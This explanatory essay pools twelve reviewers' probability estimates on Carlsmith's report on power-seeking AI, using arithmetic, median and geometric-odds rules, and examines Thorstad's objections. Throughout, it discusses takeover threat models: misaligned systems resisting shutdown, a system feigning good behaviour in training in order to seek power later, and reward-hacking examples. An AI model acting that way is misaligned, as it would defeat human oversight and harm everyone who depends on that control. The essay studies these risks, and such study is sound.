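# Pooling the reviewers' estimates on Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

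## The report, its six premises and its twelve published reviews

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a long report on whether advanced artificial intelligence could permanently take control of the future from humans. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI, and made it public in April 2021. He broke the risk into six claims, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to reach about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by permanent loss of control.

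Open Philanthropy also asked readers to answer the same questions, and twelve of them agreed to publish their answers. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% (one in five million) to above 77%. Combining them into a single number requires choosing a rule, and the usual rules give anything from about 1% to about 17%.

### What Carlsmith argues

Carlsmith starts from the observation that humans reshaped the planet by making plans and pursuing goals with unusual skill. Building agents much more intelligent than ourselves is, in his words, "playing with fire". He worries that such agents might seek power. Money, computing capacity and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system whose goals differ from what its designers intended would have a reason to pursue them. Writers on AI safety call this idea instrumental convergence. In a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective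 Altruism, Carlsmith contrasted this danger with ordinary technological accidents. A crashed plane stays where it crashed and nuclear contamination doesn't resist being cleaned up, but a misaligned agent might resist people's efforts to contain the damage.

The argument covers only systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls "APS" systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what the system would gain by holding power over people and its surroundings.

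AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, since the model may not be choosing its words to further any objective. The bar for capability is lower than "human-level AI" or superintelligence. Carlsmith deliberately erred on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might threaten nobody, and he warned readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. The broad definition makes it more likely that APS systems will exist by 2070, but should make it somewhat less likely that they will overpower everyone.

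For the premise about alignment, Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in unintended ways on any of the inputs it actually receives. A system can meet this definition even if it would misbehave in circumstances that never arise.

The six claims form a premise chain, in which each claim's probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true. The table lists them in plain words, with Carlsmith's 2021 figures.

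| Premise | By 2070, assuming every earlier premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
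| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a slightly odd sense. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, then in his sense there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer a fireproof one. So a reader can accept the Incentives premise without thinking that anybody wants a strategically aware agent for its own sake.

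Carlsmith explained some of his estimates in more depth than others, and he acknowledged this. He based the 65% for Timelines on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's other research and by expert opinion, and did not defend it at length. He gave Incentives a 20% chance of being false, to cover the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do most of the work people want from AI. He was least sure how to think about Alignment Difficulty. Training can easily produce a system whose goals are slightly off, but he expected ordinary testing to catch many dangerous systems before release unless they deceived their testers. The trillion-dollar threshold in High-Impact Failures is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought a good number of smaller warning incidents would probably happen before a failure that large. He wrote that he hadn't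 thought very much about Catastrophe.

### Multiplying the premises

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B is true on the assumption that A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and applying this step again for each further claim gives the chain rule:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

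Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. This rule is exact even if the premises are not independent, but whoever supplies the numbers must judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. Carlsmith, who gives High-Impact Failures 65%, says its probability "goes up a lot" once he supposes that the incentives are strong and that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. Somebody who instead used their unconditional estimate of a trillion-dollar AI disaster would get a final answer that is too low.

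The table's last column shows the chance that every premise up to that row holds. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates imply about a 21% chance that the first three premises would all hold, and a 13.5% chance of getting as far as the trillion-dollar failures. That 13.5% falls by more than half at the Disempowerment premise, which concerns whether people get the problem under control.

In an appendix, Carlsmith tried the argument with only three premises. He kept 65% for Timelines, put 35% on Alignment Difficulty without assuming strong incentives, and put 20% on everything after that. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, the same as his six-premise estimate. He admitted this was a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

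Carlsmith treated the product of the six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. To allow for such cases, he would have added "a percentage point or two". He was also unsure of the whole estimate. His central figure moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he used low-end and then high-end values for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

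By the time of the Harvard talk, Carlsmith had raised his probabilities, "especially for premises two through five", which brought his overall estimate above 10%, but he added that he had not pinned down his current estimates. A note in the May 2022 version of the report repeats the overall estimate. In March 2023, when he announced a shorter version for an Oxford University Press volume, Carlsmith quoted a conclusion that put the overall probability at "greater than 10%" but described the likelihood of the steps only in words, such as "quite plausible". He does not appear to have published revised figures for the separate premises.

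The rise in Carlsmith's estimate could have come from modest changes to four premises rather than a dramatic change of mind. If he had raised Incentives to 95%, Alignment Difficulty to 48%, High-Impact Failures to 77% and Disempowerment to 48%, and left the other two unchanged, the product would have roughly doubled, to 10.4%. These values are illustrative and not his own.

### The questionnaire and the people who answered it

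Open Philanthropy sent its reviewers a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which summarised each part of Carlsmith's argument, invited objections, and asked for a rough probability for each premise, conditional on all the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy wanted only "a loose sense" of the reviewer's view, because it considered even rough numbers better than words like "plausible". A footnote gave one way to interpret such numbers, in which thinking an event less than 10% likely means preferring to win $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows a 1 rather than if the event happens.

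After the six premises, the form listed Carlsmith's own probabilities, his 5% and his range of 0.1% to 40%. Reviewers then estimated the overall probability of such a catastrophe, counting only cases in which all six premises hold. Given that wording, this estimate, called the stated final from here on, should equal the chain product, which is the product of the reviewer's probabilities for the six premises. But reviewers gave the stated final as a separate answer, so the two can differ. Ben Garfinkel's are both 0.4%, while Daniel Kokotajlo's stated final is 65% and his chain product is 44%.

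Every reviewer could see Carlsmith's numbers while choosing their own, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Four of the twelve gave exactly his 80% for Incentives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner matched him on three premises in a row. These matches are weak evidence of influence, since reviewers who simply agreed with him would also have matched him. Still, the twelve estimates are not independent, because the reviewers had all just read the same report. Rohin Shah, who was not among the twelve, reported in the Alignment Newsletter in December 2021 that he had filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and arrived at 3%, which he then corrected to about 4%. He already knew the argument, however, having commented on drafts of the report.

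The reviewers came from several fields but were not a random sample. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers. Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Neel Nanda on understanding the internals of neural networks. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress and later wrote the "AI 2027" scenario together, and Aschenbrenner went on to work at OpenAI. On the form, reviewers could separately permit publication of their answers and their names. Two withheld their names. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format, so any pool of the published answers leaves out at least one review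 that Open Philanthropy received.

The answers also date from different times. Soares's comments were public by December 2021, when Shah summarised them. Carlsmith added Lifland's review to the public collection in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Later that year he added the answers of 21 superforecasters, whom the company Good Judgment had selected for their record on resolved questions.

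### What the twelve reviewers answered

The table lists the reviewers from highest to lowest stated final estimate. Carlsmith's row is included for comparison, and he is not one of the twelve reviewers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | none | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three jointly | (joint) | (joint) | above 77% |
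| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
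| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% (unclear) | 50% | none | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

Three rows do not fit the table's format. Soares rejected the six-way split. He gave one figure for something like Alignment Difficulty, assuming only Timelines, and another for everything from deployment to catastrophe. Multiplying these by his Timelines figure gives 76.7%, which rounds to the 77 in the table, and "above" means that this is a lower bound. Wallace gave no figure for Catastrophe.

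Anonymous 2's answers are the hardest to use. The figure for Timelines might be "above 99%" or "above .99%", which differ by a factor of a hundred. Carlsmith also suspected that this reviewer had misread the last premise, since the answer "far below 0.1%" would mean that permanent human disempowerment is almost certain not to be a catastrophe. Lifland's 30% is exact but doesn't cover all the risk he saw from AI. He put existential catastrophe from AI by any route at about 35 to 40%.

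The reviewers disagreed most about Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. Estimates for Alignment Difficulty ranged from Thorstad's 0.1% to the 95% that Soares gave for a similar premise. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. Soares expected society to respond so badly that people would fail at alignment even if it were not especially hard. The reviewers also disagreed about warning incidents. Anonymous 1 put High-Impact Failures at 10%, expecting early scares and feedback to prevent large failures, while Kokotajlo saw many ways in which no suitable warning might come.

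Garfinkel estimated Alignment Difficulty at 15% and gave the fullest published reasoning. He argued that if human trainers consistently penalise violence and coercion, only a very large failure of generalisation would produce a system that sets out to conquer the world. In his view, a useful assistant and a successful conqueror behave so differently that training would have to pass through many visibly alarming stages to get from one to the other. He also noted that only some products have natural failure modes. Planes can crash, but no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. He thought it an open question whether AI is more like planes or trousers in this respect.

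Carlsmith replied on the *Alignment report reviewer questions* form that he worried less about bad behaviour winning approval than about a system that behaves well during training because it is planning to gain power afterwards. Such a system would win approval for its good behaviour without losing the wrong motive, and the alarming middle stages that Garfinkel relies on would never appear. Carlsmith conceded that this is "a pretty specific kind of story" and that he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. Much of the gap between 15% and 40% seems to come from their disagreement about how likely that story is.

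Reviewers can also give the same final estimate while disagreeing about the premises, which a list of final estimates doesn't show. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both stated 2%. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, but thought they were nearly certain to cause a large failure if the earlier premises held. Anonymous 1 gave them a 90% chance of arriving, but only a 10% chance of causing such a failure.

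### Odds, log odds and three pooling rules

In a talk at Harvard, Carlsmith said that the amount of disagreement disturbed him, and that he was taking it into account in a way that was "not especially principled". Pooling rules are an attempt to do this in a more principled way. Of the three rules used here, two work on the probabilities directly and one works on odds.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

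odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 20% is odds of 0.25 (one to four), and 1% is odds of about 0.0101 (one to ninety-nine). Log odds are the natural logarithm of this number:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On the log-odds scale, 50% sits at 0, 99% at +4.60 and 1% at −4.60. Equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors, so the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 0.1% to 0.01%. On the ordinary percentage scale, the second step is a tenth the size of the first, and both are too small to notice. Log odds L convert back to a probability p by the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

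Take n people with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The arithmetic pool is their ordinary average:

arithmetic pool = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median pool is the middle probability once all of them stand in order, or the average of the two middle ones when n is even. For the geometric-odds pool, average the log odds and convert the result back:

L = (1/n) × [ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)) ]

geometric-odds pool = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

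The method has this name because averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root.

Suppose one person says 1% and another says 50%. The arithmetic pool is 25.5%, and so is the median, because there are only two estimates. For the geometric-odds pool, the log odds of −4.60 and 0 average to −2.30, which converts back to a probability of 9.1%.

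If a third person says 2%, the median and the average are no longer the same. The arithmetic pool is now 17.7%, still high because of the 50% answer. The median drops to 2% and would stay there if the 50% became 90%. The geometric-odds pool is 5.6%.

If the 1% in the pair is replaced with one in a million, the arithmetic pool hardly changes, from 25.5% to 25.0%, because the low estimate was already adding almost nothing to the sum. The geometric-odds pool falls from 9.1% to 0.1%. An estimate of exactly zero would have log odds of minus infinity and make the geometric-odds pool zero, whatever the other estimates were. An entry like Anonymous 2's "below 0.001%" therefore needs care. Any number under that ceiling gives practically the same arithmetic pool, but the geometric-odds pool depends on the number chosen.

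## Pooling the twelve final probabilities

The twelve stated final probabilities have an arithmetic mean of about 16.8% and a median of 2.75%. Pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.3%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the median and the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is about thirteen times the geometric-odds result.

Soares gave "above 77%" and Anonymous 2 gave "below 0.001%". The main calculation treats these bounds as exact answers of 77% and 0.001%.

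### The calculation

The arithmetic pool comes from the sum of the twelve percentages:

77 + 65 + 30 + 12 + 9 + 3.5 + 2 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.001 + 0.00002 = 201.401

201.401 / 12 = 16.8%

The median of the twelve final probabilities is 2.75%. This is the mean of the sixth-highest answer, Tarsney's 3.5%, and the seventh-highest, 2%, which Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave.

The twelve log odds add up to −52.175 and average −4.348, so the geometric-odds pool gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^4.348) = 1.28%. Multiplying the odds directly gives the same answer. Their product is about 2.19 × 10⁻²³, its twelfth root is 0.01293, and 0.01293 / 1.01293 = 1.28%.

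The table shows how much each reviewer adds to the arithmetic pool, in percentage points, and to the log-odds total. The last two columns give the pools recomputed without that reviewer.

| Reviewer | Stated final | Points added to arithmetic pool | Log odds | Arithmetic pool without them | Geometric-odds pool without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 77% | 6.42 | +1.21 | 11.3% | 0.8% |
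| Kokotajlo | 65% | 5.42 | +0.62 | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Lifland | 30% | 2.50 | −0.85 | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| Levinstein | 12% | 1.00 | −1.99 | 17.2% | 1.0% |
| Nanda | 9% | 0.75 | −2.31 | 17.5% | 1.1% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 0.29 | −3.32 | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| Wallace | 2% | 0.17 | −3.89 | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 0.17 | −3.89 | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.04 | −5.29 | 18.3% | 1.4% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.03 | −5.52 | 18.3% | 1.4% |
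| Anonymous 2 | 0.001% | 0.0001 | −11.51 | 18.3% | 2.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.000002 | −15.42 | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| *Total* | | *16.78* | *−52.18* | | |

Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates make up about 70% of the arithmetic total. The four lowest estimates together add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the arithmetic pool, so it would be almost the same if all four had been 0.1%, or one in a billion. The arithmetic pool is higher than nine of the twelve estimates.

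Low answers, by contrast, have the most influence on the log-odds total. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 supply about half of it, and the pool ends up lower than eight of the twelve answers. The log-odds scale is symmetrical around 50%, but Soares, the most pessimistic reviewer, is only 1.2 units above that midpoint, while Thorstad is more than 15 units below it. To cancel Thorstad's answer exactly, another reviewer would have had to put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99998%.

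### How much depends on four people

Removing people in pairs makes the dependence clearer. Without Soares and Kokotajlo, the arithmetic pool falls from 16.8% to 5.9%, close to Carlsmith's figure. Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the geometric-odds pool rises from 1.3% to 7.4%, above Carlsmith's figure. Dropping answers from only one end is not a fair way to pool, since it moves the result in a direction known beforehand. Trimming instead removes the same number of answers from each end.

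| Change to the twelve answers | Arithmetic | Median | Geometric odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Remove the two highest | 5.9% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Remove the two lowest | 20.1% | 6.25% | 7.4% |
| Trim one from each end | 12.4% | 2.75% | 2.2% |
| Trim two from each end | 7.4% | 2.75% | 3.3% |
| Trim three from each end | 4.8% | 2.75% | 3.1% |
| Raise answers below 0.001% to 0.001% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.8% |
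| Raise answers below 0.01% to 0.01% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 2.6% |
| Raise answers below 0.1% to 0.1% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 3.7% |
| Raise answers below 1% to 1% | 17.0% | 2.75% | 6.1% |
| Put Soares at 85% | 17.5% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Put Anonymous 2 at 0.0001% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.1% |

Most of the disagreement between the arithmetic and geometric-odds pools comes from the two highest and two lowest answers, which belong to Soares, Kokotajlo, Anonymous 2 and Thorstad. With all twelve answers included, the arithmetic pool is thirteen times as large as the geometric-odds pool. Without those four, the remaining answers run from 0.4% to 30%, and the arithmetic pool is 7.4%, a little over twice the geometric-odds pool of 3.3%.

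No single reviewer explains why the geometric-odds pool is below Carlsmith's 5%, though. Thorstad's answer has the most influence, but he would have had to say about 80%, with everyone else unchanged, to bring the pool up to 5%. The other eleven answers would pool to less than 5% without his, since six of them are also below 5%. Soares and Kokotajlo have more influence on the arithmetic pool. Their two answers would have to add up to 0.6%, instead of 142%, to bring it down to 5%.

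The median is the steadiest of the three, but it can still shift because there are only twelve reviewers and a gap in the middle of the list. Removing any one of the six highest reviewers moves it to 2%, and removing any one of the six lowest moves it to 3.5%. The unpublished review by an economist could have moved it as much. A thirteenth answer of any size would put the median between 2% and 3.5%, whereas the arithmetic pool could be anywhere from 15.5% to 23.2%. Counting Carlsmith as the thirteenth person gives 15.9% for the arithmetic pool, 3.5% for the median and 1.4% for the geometric-odds pool.

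The two inexact entries do not matter much. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares thought that his implied 77% was a bit too low. But his estimate cannot exceed 85%, because it requires all six premises to hold and he gave the first, Timelines, 85%. Raising his entry to 85% adds about two thirds of a percentage point to the arithmetic pool and barely changes the geometric-odds pool.

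Anonymous 2's entry has no such limit on the low side, and the form doesn't specify a minimum. Each further time that answer is divided by ten, the odds in the geometric-odds pool fall by about 17%, so an answer of 0.0001% would give a pooled probability of 1.1%.

Garfinkel also had doubts about his 0.4%. In a comment under Carlsmith's post *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he explained that his premise probabilities implied this figure, but that it had surprised him and he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". Replacing his 0.4% with 2% raises the geometric-odds pool from 1.3% to 1.5% and doesn't change the median. This fivefold change in an ordinary low estimate affects the result less than the choice of how to treat either of the two extreme estimates.

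### Where Thorstad's 0.00002% comes from

Thorstad's answers multiply as follows:

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.00000022

Thorstad's product is 0.000022%, or about one in five million. Four of his six factors are unremarkable. He gave Timelines a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and he was slightly more confident that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The product is so small because he gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1% and Disempowerment 0.5%. If both had been 40%, as in Carlsmith's report, his product would have been 0.7%, which is higher than the final probabilities that Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel stated. The geometric-odds pool of all twelve would then have been 3.0% instead of 1.3%.

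In his review, Thorstad asked for more clarity about what counts as agentic planning and how much strategic awareness a dangerous system would need. His doubts about instrumental convergence went deeper, and he developed them over the following years, in a 2024 working paper called *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and then at greater length. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks writers on AI risk run together:

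- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

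He accepts that power is useful but objects to the steps from the first claim to the second and from the second to the third. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone pursues total control over humanity, and he thinks this is not only because success is unlikely but also because most people find the prospect unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept everyone's disempowerment in order to gain more power.

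One way to show this is to argue that developers will deploy badly misaligned systems. Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely. Developers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and systems exploit the difference. One simulated agent was supposed to keep tomatoes watered, but its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Systems also carry goals from training into settings where those goals no longer fit. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But misalignment can be harmless, as in a system that overvalues green tea. Catastrophe requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or one that values something else strongly enough to outweigh it.

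Thorstad doubts that these examples scale up, because they come from very simple systems with little understanding of what people want, whereas language models understand morality and instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the expected moral reasons.

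This is weak evidence for a probability as low as 0.1%. It shows that the model can identify the right answer, but people who worry about misalignment mostly doubt that a capable system would act on that answer, not that it could identify it. Shortly before describing this exchange, Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower humanity would not help itself by announcing the plan. No one can tell such a system from a harmless one just by talking to it, and Carlsmith had this case in mind when he answered Garfinkel.

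### The theorems about power

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is to be expected, and here Thorstad's objections are stronger. He concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and rewards further in the future count for less by a discount factor γ. They define the power of a state s roughly as the agent's average ability to do well from there:

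Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the value of the best course of action starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, and subtracting it means the agent gets no credit for the state it is already in. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. One state has more options than another if, after relabelling, the paths open from it include all the paths open from the other. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it has the fewest options possible. Most ways of shuffling the rewards therefore favour staying switched on.

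Thorstad first replies that this addresses a later step in the argument. If a system is already trying to disempower humanity, the theorem gives a reason to expect it to resist shutdown, which would make it harder to stop, but no reason to expect a system to want humanity disempowered. As Turner and colleagues use the term, an agent that puts itself in a better position to save whales is also seeking power.

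His second reply replaces the model's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then designers can easily fix the problem by telling the system about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. In that case the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

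The third reply concerns the shuffling of an agent's values. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two of the states in a room on the left at 2 each, and two of the states in a room on the right at 1 each. It chooses to shut down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes it go right instead. Most such swaps lead away from shutdown, but that doesn't make the swapped values likely in a trained system. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Listing more crimes he could commit against her adds to the number of shuffled value systems that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal.

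These replies seriously weaken the inference from a count of reward functions to a forecast about trained systems. Turner and colleagues did not model training, so their theorem cannot give a probability that training goes wrong or that it goes right.

None of this supports a figure as low as 0.1%. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but he puts no number on that conclusion. Alignment Difficulty is also a weaker claim than the one he attacks, because a system can fail to be practically PS-aligned while seeking much less than total control. A reader could accept every objection in the paper and still think it quite likely that such behaviour is hard to train away.

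The paper fits the 0.5% for Disempowerment better, since Thorstad asks there why a system that seeks some power would go on to seek all of it. But the questionnaire required conditional answers, and Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises without the conditions. A reviewer who has reached Disempowerment must suppose that alignment did turn out to be much harder than misalignment, and that power-seeking systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, moral understanding and good training, Thorstad's main reasons for optimism, have failed to prevent that damage, so his 0.5% needs some other support. His doubt that any loss of power would be permanent could provide it, but he doesn't discuss permanence in the paper.

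### Anonymous 2's possible misreading

Carlsmith had some reason to suspect that Anonymous 2 misread the last premise, Catastrophe. Every other reviewer who gave it a separate probability put it at 50% or higher, while Anonymous 2 put it far below 0.1%.

Anonymous 2's main objections don't support such an unusual view. They concern the definition of APS systems, the neglect of present and future technology ecosystems, and the links between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI. Anonymous 2 also thought that misuse might provide early warnings that lead people to correct course, which is a reason to expect less disempowerment but not to think it harmless.

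Suppose the reviewer did misread the last premise and would otherwise have given it 95%. Taking Disempowerment at its 1% ceiling, Incentives at the stated 50%, and the other premises as certain gives the largest possible product:

0.50 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.5%

If "far below 1%" meant 0.1%, the product would be at most 0.05%. Replacing 0.001% with this figure raises the geometric-odds pool to 1.8%, and replacing it with the earlier, higher figure raises the pool to 2.1%. The possible misreading could therefore explain only some of the gap between the geometric-odds pool and the median. Correcting it would add at most 0.04 of a percentage point to the arithmetic pool.

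### Whether to set a floor

On the log-odds scale, the step from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Anonymous 2's 0.001% is as long as the step from Wallace's 2% to about 50%, because both multiply the odds by fifty. Raising either Thorstad's estimate to 0.001% or Wallace's to about 50% would therefore increase the geometric-odds pool from 1.3% to 1.8%.

The change in Wallace's view would be easy to recognise, but it is much harder to say how a person who believes 0.001% would differ from one who believes 0.00002%. The *Alignment report reviewer questions* explained probabilities through choices between bets, so the first person is comparing the catastrophe with one face of a hundred-thousand-sided die and the second with one face of a five-million-sided die. Checking either against a track record would take hundreds of thousands of similar forecasts. Thorstad could also have reached almost exactly 0.001%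 without any dramatic change in his views, by answering 0.7% for Alignment Difficulty and 3.5% for Disempowerment instead of 0.1% and 0.5%. Open Philanthropy had asked for only a loose sense of each reviewer's view, which easily allows for the difference between 0.1% and 0.7%.

One could therefore set a floor and raise every answer below it. Some readers also thought Thorstad's figure was absurd. One commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* "guffawed" at it and told the reviewers to practise calibration. Another suggested being more hesitant about very low probabilities within a chain than about very high ones. Giving a premise 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, whereas giving it a probability near zero makes the final answer near zero regardless of the other premises.

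A better argument for a floor starts from the chance that one's own reasoning is wrong. Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher who has debated Thorstad about the long-term future, points out that even someone who gives 99% credence to a reassuring model has to consider what follows if it is wrong. Anyone who gives a 1% chance to the view that 5% is the correct estimate must have an overall probability of at least 0.05%. To stay at 0.00002%, they must give that view a chance of no more than one in 250,000. That is a lot of confidence to have against Carlsmith's long argument, which several informed people accept, and Thorstad's published objections don't seem strong enough to justify it.

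Thorstad answered this kind of reasoning in a different dispute. In a blog essay, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he argues that very low probabilities are common. For example, he would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which all people are bound and have to hear Christmas carols forever. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and since most of them exclude one another, most must have tiny probabilities. If every possibility had to get at least 0.1%, nobody could consistently consider more than a thousand mutually exclusive ones. On this view, a strong claim has a tiny probability by default, and anyone who assigns it a larger one has to argue for it.

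This would supply the step missing from his paper, from "the arguments fail" to "the probability is very low". But it works only if Carlsmith's conclusion resembles the carols. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter gave three reasons why a different claim, that existential risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level, doesn't resemble them. That claim is much less specific than the carols, people have offered arguments for it, and people have motives to bring part of it about. The first two reasons also apply to Carlsmith's conclusion. The third doesn't, since hardly anyone wants humanity to lose power, although companies do want to build the systems he worries about.

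Thorstad has also written, in an online comment, that he prefers to let readers choose their own probabilities, and that almost all of his readers have less confidence in the claims he criticises than he does. By his account, journals most often reject these papers because referees or editors find the criticised positions too weak to deserve a reply. His answer may therefore be less unusual among academic philosophers than it looks in a list of twelve people, although the referees are not forecasters and his readers are not a random sample. He has also described stating credences as often harmful, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on exactly how small his own probability is.

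The size of the floor is also a problem, because it largely determines the result. The geometric-odds pool is 1.8% with a floor of 0.001%, 3.7% with a floor of 0.1% and 6.1% with a floor of 1%. The essay on the nontrivial probability gambit lists some thresholds below which writers have proposed discounting probabilities when making decisions. Condorcet suggested about 10⁻⁵, Borel 10⁻⁶, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Thorstad's 2 × 10⁻⁷ is below the first two and far above the third. These thresholds don't help with choosing a floor, because discounting moves small probabilities towards zero, where the geometric-odds pool breaks down.

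A floor of 0.1% multiplies Thorstad's answer by 5,000. For his premises to produce 0.1%, he would have had to put both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment at about 15%, which is Garfinkel's figure for Alignment Difficulty. Applying this floor therefore replaces Thorstad's view of the argument with something close to Garfinkel's. That may well be an improvement, but it is a judgement about AI risk and should be defended as one. A floor of 0.001% treats the two lowest answers as tied. It discards only the factor of fifty between them, which neither reviewer's reasoning can support, and gives a geometric-odds pool of 1.8%.

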